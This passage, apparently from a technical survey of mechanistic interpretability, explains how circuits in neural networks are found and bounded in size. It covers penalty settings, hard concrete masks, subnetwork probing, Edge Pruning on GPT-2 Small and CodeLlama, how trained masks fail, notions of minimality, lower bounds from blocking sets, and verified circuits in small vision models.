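| 0.0001 | 0.32 | 0.20 | B |
| 0.0003 | 0.36 | 0.36 | Tie |
| 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.92 | A |

B's 600 extra edges reduce the divergence by 0.18, or 0.0003 per edge, so A wins whenever λ is higher than that.

Some circuits don't minimize the total loss at any λ. Suppose circuit C has 500 edges and a divergence of 0.25. It has a lower total loss than A only if λ is below about 0.00017, and a lower total loss than B only if λ is above about 0.00043. If we accept any divergence up to 0.25, C is the smallest acceptable circuit of the three, but a search that only varies λ will miss it and return B, which has 800 edges.

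Values of λ from different papers are hard to compare because some researchers penalise the fraction of components kept instead of the number. On GPT-2 Small's graph of 32,491 edges, a λ of 0.0003 per edge is equivalent to a λ of about 9.7 on the fraction of edges kept.

### The hard concrete distribution

Gradient descent relies on how the objective responds to a small change in a mask. The number of components kept doesn't change smoothly, because it stays the same until a mask reaches exactly 0 and then drops by one. We could penalise the sum of the masks instead, but shrinking every mask a little would reduce that penalty, so training might end with thousands of masks at 0.3 and no clear circuit.

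Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L₀ Regularization*, found a way around this while trying to make networks smaller and faster. In their method, each mask is random, and training adjusts the probabilities. Every component has a trainable number a. At each training step, the computer draws a random number u between 0 and 1 for each component and calculates

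s = σ((log(u / (1 − u)) + a) / β)

z = min(1, max(0, 1.2s − 0.1)).

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. β is a fixed setting called the temperature, and z is the mask. The second line stretches the range of s to run from −0.1 to 1.1, then sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. Without this step, a mask could get close to 0 but never reach it. The resulting distribution of z is called the hard concrete distribution.

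For example, when β = 0.5 and a = 0, a draw of u = 0.2 gives s = 0.059, which stretches to −0.029, so the mask is 0. If u is 0.5, the mask is 0.5, and if u is 0.8, the mask is 1. The mask is exactly 0 in about 23% of draws and exactly 1 equally often. If training lowers a to −3, the mask is 0 in 86% of draws, and if training raises a to 3, the mask is 1 equally often.

The probability that a mask is not 0 has a simple formula:

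P(z ≠ 0) = σ(a + β log 11).

The sum of these probabilities is the expected number of components kept. It changes smoothly with every a, unlike the count itself, so gradient descent can reduce it. Each training step also runs the network with one random draw of the masks to estimate the behavioural error.

After training, researchers stop drawing random numbers and calculate each mask from *a* alone. Some masks will still be fractions, but a component is either in a circuit or not, so researchers round each mask to 0 or 1. Rounding changes the network that training optimised, so they have to measure the circuit's faithfulness again.

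### Subnetwork probing

Subnetwork probing was the first of these methods to enter circuit research. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) originally designed it, in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, to find out what BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, had learned about grammar. Researchers usually tested this by training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict properties such as each word's part of speech from BERT's activations. But a powerful enough probe can learn the task by itself, so its success may be only weak evidence of what BERT has learned.

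Cao and colleagues instead trained a small output layer and a mask that sets some of BERT's weights to zero. A mask can only remove parts of BERT, so it is less able than a standard probe to learn something new. The masked network was also more accurate than the probe. On parsing (working out how the words in a sentence depend on each other), it scored 86.9, against 76.7 for the probe and 89.9 when they retrained all of BERT.

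They measured the complexity of a probe in bits, with one bit for each mask. By making groups of weights share a mask, they could vary the complexity from 72 bits, with one mask for each of BERT's 72 large weight matrices, to about 42 million bits, with one for each weight. For parsing and parts of speech, 72 bits were enough for high accuracy. The number of bits counts the on/off choices in the search and doesn't measure how many weights remain, since each matrix that the mask keeps has about 590,000 weights.

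The penalty gives more information about size. These are the scores as Cao and colleagues raised λ, which in their version multiplies the fraction of weights kept:

| Task | λ = 1 | λ = 5 | λ = 25 | λ = 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 93.4 | 92.4 | 90.7 | 84.9 |
| Parsing | 86.9 | 86.0 | 83.1 | 74.5 |
| Recognising names | 87.9 | 84.5 | 72.3 | 50.7 |

A network's ability to tag parts of speech survives heavy pruning much better than its ability to recognise names. This could mean that tagging needs a smaller mechanism, though it may also be easier for the output layer to do with whatever remains after pruning.

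Conmy and colleagues made three changes to turn subnetwork probing into a search for circuits. They removed the output layer, so that the masked network has to produce the answer itself. They trained the mask to match the full model's output, measured by KL divergence, instead of the correct labels. They also put the masks on the activations of components such as heads and MLPs. A mask of 0 replaces an activation with its corrupted value rather than with zero. They ran the search with 32 values of λ, from 0.01 to 250.

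The third change mattered a great deal. With corrupted activations, the method scored between 0.81 and 0.94 at matching the three circuits found by hand. With zeros, it scored between 0.16 and 0.49, which is worse than guessing.

The adapted method can overestimate a circuit's size in edges, because it masks nodes and Conmy and colleagues counted every edge between the nodes it kept. For example, ten heads in ten different layers form 45 pairs. Each pair has separate edges for the query, key and value inputs, so the count is 135 edges even if the mechanism uses only a dozen of them.

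### Edge Pruning

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, put the masks on the edges. If an edge carries the value y on the clean prompt and ỹ on the corrupted one, and its mask is z, the receiving component gets

z × y + (1 − z) × ỹ.

If y is 2.0, ỹ is 0.5 and z is 0.8, the component receives 1.7. Setting the mask to 0 is interchange ablation, so the search trains on the same ablation that researchers later use to test the circuit.

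In a standard transformer, each component adds its output to the residual stream and later components receive only the total, so weakening one head's signal to one later component would weaken it for all of them. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore rewrote the model to keep a list of all earlier outputs, which they call a disentangled residual stream. Each component then takes its own weighted sum of the list, with the masks as weights. The model computes the same function as before when every mask is 1, but it needs more memory.

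They also gave each node a mask that multiplies the masks of all its outgoing edges. With edge masks alone, the search tended to stop while the circuit was still large. The node masks let the search remove a node and all its outgoing edges at once.

#### The sparsity target

Instead of a fixed λ, Edge Pruning has a target. Sparsity, s, is the share of edges removed, and t is the target sparsity. The penalty is

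λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)².

Training adjusts the masks to reduce the total loss and adjusts λ₁ and λ₂ to increase it, so the pressure to meet the target grows for as long as the circuit misses it. The squared term also lets training settle on a circuit like C, which no fixed λ would select.

On GPT-2 Small, training lasts 3,000 steps, and t rises gradually over the first 2,500. Adjusting t changes the circuit's size but doesn't fix it in advance, so Bhaskar and colleagues learn the size only after the run. Runs usually remove a slightly smaller fraction of the edges than t, so they recommend setting t above 1, even though that would literally mean removing more than all the edges.

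To round the masks, they average them and keep that share of the edges. If the average is 0.03, they keep the 3% of edges with the highest masks. The resulting cut-off is usually between 0.2 and 0.8. They can also choose a different cut-off to get a circuit of an exact size.

#### Results on GPT-2 Small

Bhaskar and colleagues compared Edge Pruning with ACDC and EAP on four datasets. On IOI with a single template and on gendered pronouns, Edge Pruning was about as faithful as the other methods for large circuits and slightly better for small ones. It was clearly better on Greater-Than and on IOI with 30 templates. On the 30-template dataset, its circuit with 1.2% of the edges (about 390) was as faithful as ACDC's with 3.2% (about 1,040).

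They also gave all three methods more IOI prompts to search with, keeping the circuits at 3.4% of the edges, or about 1,100:

| Method | KL, 200 prompts | Time | KL, 100,000 prompts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | Not run | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

The circuits from ACDC and EAP did worse than choosing between the two names at random, which would give a divergence of 0.69. Edge Pruning's running time hardly changes because it always takes 3,000 steps with 32 prompts each.

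ACDC is probably better than this suggests. Khadka's ACDC circuit for IOI had only 211 edges and a faithfulness of at least 0.9, though with different prompts and a different score. More recently, *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) ran Edge Pruning on IOI from three random starting points. The smallest circuits tested that recovered at least 85% of the logit difference had 256, 268 and 268 edges. EAP-IG needed 6,498 edges to meet the same standard. The paper's ACDC circuit had 402 edges and recovered 89%, but the paper didn't look for the smallest ACDC circuit that would pass. So on IOI, Edge Pruning seems to find moderately smaller circuits than ACDC and far smaller ones than ranking.

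#### CodeLlama-13B

Bhaskar and colleagues then ran Edge Pruning on CodeLlama-13B, a programming model from Meta with 13 billion weights. It was over 100 times the size of the models on which researchers usually ran automatic circuit searches in 2024. The model's graph has 3,872,820 edges. The model's task was to decide whether an expression such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)" is true. They looked for one circuit for prompts that state the task as an instruction, and another for prompts that give three solved examples.

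| Circuit | Edges | Accuracy with instruction | Accuracy with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% |
| Found with instruction | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% |
| Found with examples | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% |
| Edges in both circuits | 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% |

Each circuit has less than 0.04% of the model's edges and comes within three percentage points of the model's accuracy. Two random sets of these sizes would share fewer than one edge on average, but the two circuits share 653. Bhaskar and colleagues take this as a sign that the model uses much of the same mechanism for both kinds of prompt. The shared edges also do the task fairly well by themselves.

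Accuracy makes the circuits look more faithful than they are. The instruction circuit's accuracy is only 2.75 points below the model's, but it gives a different answer from the model on 10% of the prompts. On some of these prompts the circuit is right and the model is wrong, which offsets some of the circuit's new errors. A circuit could also reach 50% accuracy by guessing, since there are only two possible answers.

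Each search took 32 high-end graphics processors about 35 hours, and a circuit of more than 1,000 edges was still too large to explain in full. But the researchers found a pair of heads that may evaluate expressions of the form "a and b". The earlier head attends from the word "and" to a. The later head attends from b to "and", where it reads the earlier head's output.

### Mask methods since 2024

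Several groups have since tried to reduce the computation required or change what the masks cover. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) uses EAP to discard most edges quickly and then runs Edge Pruning on the rest. Edge Pruning can't restore edges that EAP wrongly discards, and EAP tends to give low scores to the early steps of a mechanism. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) returns to masking nodes, but at every scale from whole blocks down to single neurons.

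DiscoGP, a method from 2025, masks edges and can also mask weights. It trains circuits to work with everything else set to zero. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes its objective as the sum of the behavioural error, a penalty on size, and a completeness term that discourages circuits whose removal leaves a network that can still do the task. Zero ablation tends to make circuits larger. The completeness term can too, because it may require backup components that the circuit doesn't need for the task.

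*Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) applies DiscoGP to speech models. *CircuitTree* (2026) uses it to find separate circuits for different speech sounds, then combines these circuits into a system that transcribes syllables.

All these methods train a new mask for every task. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) tries to avoid this by training a second network on models and tasks with known circuits to predict the mask for a new model and task. If the known circuits contain surplus edges, the second network will probably learn to include surplus edges too.

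### How trained masks go wrong

#### Local optima

Gradient descent stops when no small change to the masks reduces the objective, so it can miss a much better set of masks further away. Suppose a signal can reach the output through two edges in series or through three others, and training has kept the three and set the masks on the two to 0. Raising only one of those two masks adds to the penalty without letting the signal through, because the other still blocks it, so the search keeps three edges when two would do. Random draws of the masks can sometimes get the search out of such a position, but once a mask is almost certain to be 0, the draws in which it would help are rare.

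Bhaskar and colleagues tested how much the result depends on chance by running Edge Pruning from 12 random starting points on each of three tasks. The circuits had nearly the same size and faithfulness every time, but when two were compared, usually only 50% to 70% of the edges found in either circuit were in both. At 60%, two circuits of 800 edges have 600 in common. All 12 runs had the same sparsity target, so the similar sizes aren't evidence that the circuits are as small as possible.

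A trained mask can keep far more edges than the task needs, and other searches can reveal this. Chen and colleagues used the DiscoGP objective on IOI in GPT-2 Small and found a circuit with 1,158 edges that always scored the right name above the wrong one. They also found a circuit with three edges that could do the task. If the criterion is accuracy, 1,158 is therefore a very loose upper bound, though a circuit that had to match the model's logits would probably need more than three edges.

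#### The penalty and the rounding

Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that masks avoid ACDC's dependence on the order of the edges but add other settings, including the penalty weight, the learning rate and the starting values. When Bhaskar and colleagues tried Edge Pruning on a tiny network that reverses lists, they found it easy to apply too little or too much pressure to remove edges, and solved the problem by lengthening training to 6,000 steps. Because the size of a circuit found with only one setting may mostly reflect that setting, it is safer to try several, as with ACDC's tolerance.

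Rounding the masks to 0 or 1 after training can change the circuit's size. Suppose training leaves 300 masks at 1, 200 at about 0.4, and the rest at 0. A cut-off of 0.5 gives a circuit of 300 edges, and a cut-off of 0.3 gives 500. Edge Pruning's rule keeps 380 edges, the sum of the masks. None of these circuits behaves exactly like the trained network, in which 200 edges carried a blend of about 40% clean and 60% corrupted signal. If that blend was cancelling an error elsewhere, the rounded circuit may do much worse.

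DiscoGP reduces this problem by rounding the masks whenever it runs the network during training, and treating them as smooth only when it calculates gradients. The masks are therefore all-or-nothing during training, as they are in the final circuit. However, this technique makes the gradients systematically wrong, as Louizos and colleagues had noted.

#### A new way to do the task

A mask can't change a network's weights, but it can choose among an enormous number of smaller networks built from them. On GPT-2 Small, Edge Pruning makes 32,491 on/off choices, often guided by only 200 prompts. It may find a combination of edges that does the task in a way the full model doesn't. (Masks can even have some success in networks with random weights.)

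This is more likely if the objective rewards right answers. When Conmy and colleagues had their search methods optimise logit difference on IOI, some small circuits reached a difference of more than 15, compared with about 4 for the full model. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) uses a method that also adjusts the network's weights during the search. It trains the circuit to match the original model's output because, according to the paper, rewarding correct labels would let the network relearn the answer through whatever path was left.

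Training a circuit to match the model's output helps, but it doesn't solve the problem. Zhang, Geng and colleagues trained their Edge Pruning circuits with KL divergence, then tested them on the IOI prompts that GPT-2 Small gets wrong. With mean ablation, the circuits repeated only 11.4% of the model's errors and, because there are only two names to choose from, answered the other 88.6% correctly. GPT-2 Small is wrong on fewer than 1 in 100 IOI prompts, so reproducing its errors does little to reduce the training loss.

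ACDC's circuit repeated 11.8% of the errors and the hand-found circuit repeated 15.2%, so masks are not much worse than other methods at reproducing errors. The influences that cause errors may lie outside any small circuit. When Zhang, Geng and colleagues added 63 nodes (each a head at one token position) to the hand-found circuit, the share of errors it repeated rose from 14% to 75%.

The same Edge Pruning circuits had met the 85% requirement under interchange ablation, where they recovered 100% of the logit difference. With mean ablation they recovered 149%, so their close match to the model didn't hold when the values outside the circuit changed.

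A circuit that does the task in a new way is still faithful if it passes the test, so its size is an upper bound on the size of the smallest faithful circuit. But it doesn't bound the size of the mechanism the model normally uses, which could be much larger.

One way to check for this problem is to remove each of the circuit's edges twice, once from the circuit and once from the full model, and compare the effects. Bhaskar and colleagues did this for one circuit on each of their four GPT-2 Small datasets. Every edge that mattered to the model also mattered to the circuit by a similar amount, which suggests that the circuits were using parts of the model's real mechanism. Removing some other edges had no effect on the model but a small effect on the circuit. The model may have backups for these edges, which the mask had removed from the circuit.

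## Proving that no smaller circuit exists

When a search finds a circuit of 300 edges, a circuit of 200 might also have been enough. To rule that out, we need to prove that no smaller subgraph is faithful. Hadad and colleagues developed a method for finding such proofs and tried it on a small image classifier. The method depends on faithfulness being monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit always leaves it faithful. The usual tests of faithfulness aren't monotonic.

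### Four meanings of "minimal"

Once we have fixed the graph, the ablation and the threshold, every subgraph is either faithful or not. A faithful circuit can then be minimal in four senses, from weakest to strongest:

- It is quasi-minimal if it has at least one component whose removal makes it unfaithful. This notion comes from Adolfi and colleagues.
- It is locally minimal if removing any single component makes it unfaithful.
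- It is subset-minimal if removing any group of components, large or small, makes it unfaithful.
- It is cardinally minimal if no faithful circuit anywhere in the network has fewer components.

Only a cardinally minimal circuit is a smallest faithful circuit. The six-node toy network shows how the four notions differ. Its nodes are v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂ and v₆ = 0, and its output is their exclusive or, which equals x₂. Of its 64 subgraphs, 16 give the right output on every input. Half of these contain v₁, both or neither of v₂ and v₃, and both or neither of v₄ and v₅. The other half leave out v₁ and contain exactly one node from each pair. Adding v₆ never changes the output.

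| Notion | Circuits that qualify | Sizes in nodes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | 16 | 1 to 6 | All six nodes |
| Locally minimal | 8 | 1, 2, 3 or 5 | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | 5 | 1 or 2 | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | 1 | 1 | v₁ |

The full network still computes x₂ without v₆ but not without v₁, so it is only quasi-minimal. The circuit of v₁, v₂ and v₃ fails if any single node is removed, since removing v₁ leaves 0 and removing v₂ or v₃ leaves x₁ ⊕ x₂. It still works if v₂ and v₃ are removed together, however, so it isn't subset-minimal. The circuit of v₂ and v₄ is subset-minimal, because neither node computes x₂ by itself, but it is twice the size of v₁ alone.

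Hadad and colleagues give the circuit v₁ to v₅ as an example of a quasi-minimal circuit, and say that it isn't minimal in any stricter sense. But it is locally minimal by their definition, because removing any one of the five nodes changes the output. So even in a network this small, a locally minimal circuit can be five times as large as the smallest one.

### What each search guarantees

The cost of a search depends on how many times it has to check whether a circuit is faithful. For a graph of n components, the figures are:

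| Search | Guarantee | Checks | Checks for GPT-2 Small's 32,491 edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | Returns a quasi-minimal circuit | About log₂ n | 15 |
| One pass, deleting one component at a time | Visits a quasi-minimal circuit along the way | n | 32,491 |
| Repeated passes until nothing more can go | Returns a locally minimal circuit | Up to n(n + 1)/2 | Up to 528 million |

As with ACDC, a single pass can keep a component that later deletions make unnecessary. The worst case for repeated passes is when each pass removes only one component.

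Even a locally minimal circuit can be much larger than the smallest one. Hadad and colleagues prove this with a network that takes a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs x + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x). One node carries x, two more cancel each other, and an output node adds them up. The network can have any number of cancelling pairs. With 100 pairs it has 202 nodes, and deleting any one of them changes the output. A search that tries deleting one node at a time therefore returns all 202, in whatever order it tries them, although the node carrying x and the output node are enough.

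*An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* found the same problem in the criteria that Wang and colleagues proposed for the IOI circuit. In its example, node A does the task alone, while two other nodes always output −1 and +1. The circuit of all three nodes is faithful, complete and minimal by those criteria, and so is the circuit containing only A. If the two constants don't cancel exactly, the circuit containing only A is more faithful than the three-node circuit.

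Wang and colleagues' criterion for minimality is weaker than local minimality. A node passes if removing it makes a large difference after we have removed some other nodes of our choice. Suppose a task needs A and either B₁ or its backup B₂. The circuit of all three nodes passes, because each B node matters once the other is gone. This criterion suits researchers who want a circuit to include backups, but such a circuit is larger than the task requires.

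The result also depends on how finely we divide the graph into nodes. If we merge the −1 and +1 nodes into one node that outputs 0, we can delete that node without harm, so the full circuit is no longer minimal.

Checking subset-minimality directly means testing every subset of the circuit. The 84-edge circuit for Greater-Than that Khadka obtained with ACDC has about 2 × 10^25 subsets. If faithfulness is monotonic, a single pass of deletions is enough. Suppose the pass returned a circuit C that contained a smaller faithful circuit C′. Take a component of C that isn't in C′. When the pass tested that component, the circuit without it still contained all of C′, so by monotonicity it was faithful, and the pass would have deleted the component.

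The result can still be larger than the smallest faithful circuit. In the earlier example with edges a, b and c, faithfulness is monotonic because adding edges never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful. But a search that tries removing a first still returns b and c instead of a alone.

### Lower bounds from blocking sets

A blocking set is a set whose ablation from the full network destroys faithfulness. If faithfulness is monotonic, every faithful circuit contains at least one member of each blocking set. Suppose a faithful circuit C contained no member of a blocking set B. Then C would lie inside the network that remains after we ablate B. By monotonicity, that network would be faithful too, which contradicts the definition of a blocking set.

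If we find three blocking sets, no two of which share a component, every faithful circuit needs a different component from each, so it has at least three. If ablating three edges together breaks the behaviour, that single test rules out every subgraph containing none of them, which is an eighth of all subgraphs.

Overlapping blocking sets can give a better bound. A hitting set contains at least one member of every blocking set on a list. The size of the smallest such set, the minimum hitting set, is a lower bound on circuit size, and it is the strongest bound this argument can give from the list. If the list includes every blocking set, the minimum hitting set is itself a smallest faithful circuit.

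Hadad and colleagues turn this into an algorithm that tests single components, then pairs, then triples. In an invented network with components p, q, r, s and u, the behaviour needs p and any two of q, r and s, while u does nothing.

1. Ablating each component alone shows that only p is a blocking set. The minimum hitting set is p, so the bound is one. The algorithm checks whether p alone is faithful, and it isn't.
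2. The algorithm then tests the six pairs that don't include p. Ablating q and r, q and s, or r and s breaks the behaviour.
3. A hitting set now needs p and two of q, r and s. The bound is three.
4. The algorithm checks p, q and r, and finds them faithful. Since the upper and lower bounds are both three, this is a smallest faithful circuit.

Using only disjoint blocking sets would have given a bound of two, because any two of the three pairs share a component. Finding a minimum hitting set is NP-complete, but solvers can often find one quickly.

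### Why the bound needs monotonicity

The smallest faithful circuit in the toy network has one node, but single-node ablations seem to give a lower bound of five. Ablating any one of v₁ to v₅ breaks the full network, so the nodes look like five disjoint blocking sets. None of them is a blocking set, because for each node there is a faithful circuit that excludes it. For example, v₂ and v₄ are faithful without v₁. One-at-a-time deletion also returns five nodes, so the false lower bound equals the upper bound, and anyone who trusted both would conclude that five was the minimum.

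Monotonicity fails in language models too. The 13-head IOI circuit matches GPT-2 Small's logit difference more closely than the 26-head circuit that contains it, so if the maximum allowed error falls between the two circuits' errors, only the smaller circuit is faithful.

Ordinary ablation tests can still give a valid bound if we require a circuit to be faithful and to stay faithful when we add back any other components. This requirement is monotonic by definition. If ablating B from the full network breaks the behaviour, no circuit that avoids B can meet the requirement, because adding back everything outside B would make it unfaithful. In the toy network, only the circuit of v₁ to v₅ and the full network meet the requirement, so five is the correct minimum under it.

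Whether that is the better question depends on why we want to know the circuit's size. The single node v₁ can do the task, but adding v₂ back to the circuit ruins its output, so we learn little from v₁ alone about how the whole network reaches its answer. If we only want to know how few components could do the task, the answer is still one.

### Making faithfulness monotonic

Hadad and colleagues take a related approach. They require a circuit to match the network on every input z in a region Z, while the components outside it take their activations from any input z′ in a second region Z′:

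|f_C(z | C̄ = activations on z′) − f_G(z)| ≤ δ.

Here f_G is the network's output, f_C is the circuit's output, C̄ is everything outside the circuit, and δ is the tolerance. They prove that this kind of faithfulness is monotonic under two conditions. The first is that Z′ includes all of Z. When we add a component to the circuit, its activation comes from z instead of z′. Since z is also in Z′, the smaller circuit already had to be faithful when the component took that value.

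The second condition is that combining some components' activations from one input with the rest from another always gives a combination that a single input in Z′ could have produced. Hadad and colleagues call this closure under concatenation. Without it, adding a node to a working circuit can make it fail, as the toy network shows. If the circuit is v₁ alone, and the other nodes all take their values from one other input, v₂ and v₃ still cancel, as do v₄ and v₅, so the output is always right. If we add v₂ to the circuit, it takes its value from the current input while v₃ keeps its value from the other one. They no longer cancel, and the larger circuit fails.

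Read literally, the second condition requires every neuron after the first layer of a multi-layer network to be constant across Z′, which would make the output constant as well. This is because the first layer's activations determine those of the second. If we take the whole first layer from one image and a second-layer neuron from another, no single image produces that combination unless the neuron has the same value on both. Hadad and colleagues calculate their lower bounds on a network with three layers of neurons. Their theorem almost certainly doesn't apply to it, so those bounds are valid only if faithfulness happens to be monotonic in that network.

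One repair would be to give each ablated component its own range of values, wide enough to include anything it could compute while other components are ablated. A circuit would have to be faithful for every combination of values from these ranges. Adding a component to the circuit would then only remove cases from the test, so faithfulness would be monotonic. But the test would be stricter, so the circuits would probably be larger.

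### Verified circuits in small vision models

To check every input in a region, Hadad and colleagues use α,β-CROWN, a program that proves properties of neural networks. They join a copy of the circuit to the full network and ask whether the two outputs can differ by more than δ. The program calculates guaranteed limits on the outputs over the whole region and splits the problem into smaller cases when the limits are too loose. It can end with a proof, a counterexample or a timeout.

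They tested four networks:

- a classifier of handwritten digits, trained on the MNIST dataset, with 34 neurons and 10,479 weights (the paper also gives 31 neurons, but its layers of 13, 11 and 10 add up to 34)
- a classifier of German traffic signs (GTSRB), with 48 convolutional filters
- a classifier of small photographs (CIFAR-10), with 72 filters
- TaxiNet, which guides a taxiing aircraft from pictures of the runway, with 8 filters.

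For each circuit they took a few images, usually three of the same class, and deleted components one at a time, using zero ablation. One version of the search checked each deletion only on those images. The other accepted a deletion only with a proof that the circuit still matched the network on every image in which each pixel differed by at most a small amount, between 0.001 and 0.015 depending on the network. They then ran the verifier on the circuits from both versions. These are averages over about 100 circuits per network:

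| Network | Size, sampled search | Proven to match nearby images | Size, verified search | Time, verified search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 12.6 neurons | 19.2% | 15.8 neurons | 612 s |
| GTSRB | 28.9 filters | 27.6% | 29.6 filters | 991 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 filters | 46.5% | 19.2 filters | 2,971 s |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 filters | 9.5% | 6.8 filters | 180 s |

The verified search guarantees that every circuit it returns matches the network on nearby images. The sampled search took less than a third of a second on average, but most of its circuits failed on some image almost identical to one they had passed. Hadad and colleagues left out the few cases where the verifier timed out.

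They describe the two kinds of circuit as comparable in size, which is fair for this table but not for another metric they used. When they required only that the winning digit keep at least half its lead over the runner-up, the average MNIST circuit had 5.2 neurons in the sampled search and 12.0 in the verified one. Circuit size also depends heavily on the size of the region. As the permitted change in each pixel rose from 0.005 to 0.05, the verified MNIST circuits grew from 14.5 neurons to 28.8, which is most of the network.

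#### Varying the ablation

In a second experiment, Hadad and colleagues kept the images fixed and required the circuit to work with any activations that nearby images could produce in the rest of the network. Circuits found with zero or mean ablation passed this test 33% to 63% of the time. On MNIST, the verified circuits had 17.0 neurons, compared with 20.0 for those found with zero ablation.

This is probably because the ablation is mild. The replacement activations come from images that look the same as the original, so they carry nearly all the same information. When the permitted change was only 0.005, the verified circuits shrank to 11.3 neurons. If it were zero, every ablated neuron would keep its normal activation, and an empty circuit would be perfectly faithful. The sizes therefore measure how many neurons must be allowed to respond to tiny changes in the image, which is a much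 narrower question than how many it takes to recognise the digit.

#### The lower bounds

The third experiment combined the two requirements on 50 single MNIST images. Pixels could change by up to 0.01 in the circuit's input and up to 0.012 in the images that supplied the ablated activations. Hadad and colleagues looked for blocking sets of up to three neurons, which meant thousands of verifier runs per image, each limited to 30 seconds. The runs were independent, so 14 could go at once.

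No circuit from the one-pass search was smaller than the lower bound for its image, and some were equal to it. In some cases, the verifier also certified the minimum hitting set as faithful. If monotonicity holds, these circuits are proven to be the smallest, even though the network has about 17 billion subgraphs. But the agreement isn't evidence of monotonicity, since the false bound in the toy network also agrees with the search.

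For one image, the procedure returned an empty circuit, which Hadad and colleagues excluded. It was a valid answer to their question, and it shows how little these ablations can disturb the network.

If a deletion search treats a timeout as a failure, it may keep a component it could have removed, but this only loosens the upper bound. A blocking set, however, needs an actual counterexample, so counting a timeout as one could make the lower bound false.

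### How far this is from language models

GPT-2 Small has about 12,000 times as many weights as the MNIST network. According to Hadad and colleagues, current verifiers can handle some image networks with millions of weights, but transformers remain a major challenge. Regions of nearby inputs also make less sense for text, because a small change to the numbers that represent a token usually doesn't produce another token.

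Researchers can avoid the verifier by requiring faithfulness only on a finite list of prompts. Each ablation test is then an ordinary run of the model. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, so testing every set of up to three takes about 498,000 ablations, which is feasible. If the components are edges instead of heads, there are 5.7 trillion sets of three, but researchers don't have to test them all, because any blocking sets they find give a valid bound. As with the toy network, the bound would apply to circuits that stay faithful when components are added back. None of the circuit sizes given earlier for GPT-2 Small has even this kind of lower bound.

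Such a bound might also be very weak. Suppose 100 neurons each contribute 1% of an output, and we accept a circuit that recovers at least 90% of it. The smallest faithful circuit has 90 neurons. But ablating ten or fewer neurons doesn't break faithfulness, so a search for blocking sets of up to three neurons would find none and give a bound of zero. Finding nine disjoint blocking sets of 11 neurons each would raise the bound to nine. To prove that the smallest circuit has 90 neurons, we would need many overlapping sets, or an argument that uses the fact that all the neurons contribute equally.

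Lower bounds have one advantage over upper bounds when researchers can test only some of the possible prompts. If a circuit has to be right on every prompt, adding prompts can only make the task harder, so a lower bound from 200 prompts also holds for any larger set that includes them. An upper bound may not hold for the larger set, because the circuit that was right on the first 200 prompts could be wrong on a new one. The argument for lower bounds doesn't work if the circuit only has to reach a certain average faithfulness.

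*Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) gives an example about a classifier's inputs instead of its components. The classifier reads a digit as 16 blocks, each with four possible values. On 510 test images, 11 blocks are enough to determine all its decisions, but 15 are needed for all 4.3 billion possible images. For each of the four extra blocks, Simas gives two images that match on the other 14 blocks in the set but get different answers, which proves that the block can't be dropped. The classifier is a decision tree, and its structure made it possible to check the claim for all the images without going through them individually. A proof about a transformer would need some comparable structure.

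### Why a failed search is weak evidence

Without a proof, a program's failure to find a smaller circuit is good evidence that none exists only if the program usually succeeds when one does. In the network with 100 cancelling pairs, deleting one node at a time never finds the smaller circuit. Repeating the search a hundred times in different orders would give the same answer every time, about 100 times too large.

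A search can miss smaller circuits in real networks too. EAP-IG missed the small circuit that ACDC found for the simple syllogism. When Anani and colleagues reran EAP-IG on parts of the dataset, they got stable circuits with up to 80% fewer edges than its ordinary ones, at the same or higher accuracy.

A failed search is stronger evidence that no smaller circuit exists if several quite different methods fail, or if the method has found the true minimum on similar networks where the minimum is known. Testing every subgraph would show whether a smaller circuit exists, but even for small perceptrons, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) had to limit which circuits it tested because there were too many. Statistical tests of minimality, which *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applies to six published circuits, are more practical but don't prove a lower bound on circuit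 size.

### Smaller circuits outside the network

The smallest equivalent circuit can be smaller than any faithful subgraph, so a proven lower bound on faithful subgraphs may not apply to it. For example, suppose the output of the 100 neurons that each contribute 1% is a copy of the input x. If we require exact agreement and use zero ablation, each neuron is a blocking set by itself. Only the full set is faithful, so monotonicity holds and the bound of 100 is exact. But one neuron with a weight 100 times as large would compute the same function.

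That neuron isn't in the network, so no search over subgraphs could find it. The proof shows how many of its parts this network needs, given how training arranged them, but not whether the task itself is complicated.

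## Redundant components and several circuits for one behaviour

Suppose a network's output needs a signal that components A₁ and A₂ both supply, and either one is enough. The smallest faithful circuit contains only one of them, so two circuits tie for smallest, and we have no reason to prefer one over the other as "the" circuit. A full account of the mechanism contains both components, because both are running and the network would keep working if it lost either. We therefore count one component or two, depending on whether we want the smallest faithful circuit or the full mechanism.

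### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe circuits as combinations of OR gates like this one and two other kinds of gate. In an AND gate, the receiving node needs all its incoming signals. In an ADDER gate, each signal adds its own amount. They built all three in a tiny transformer like the one that Conmy and colleagues used for their OR gate. These are the outputs of the node that the two heads feed:

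| Gate | Both signals arrive | One arrives | Neither arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 |
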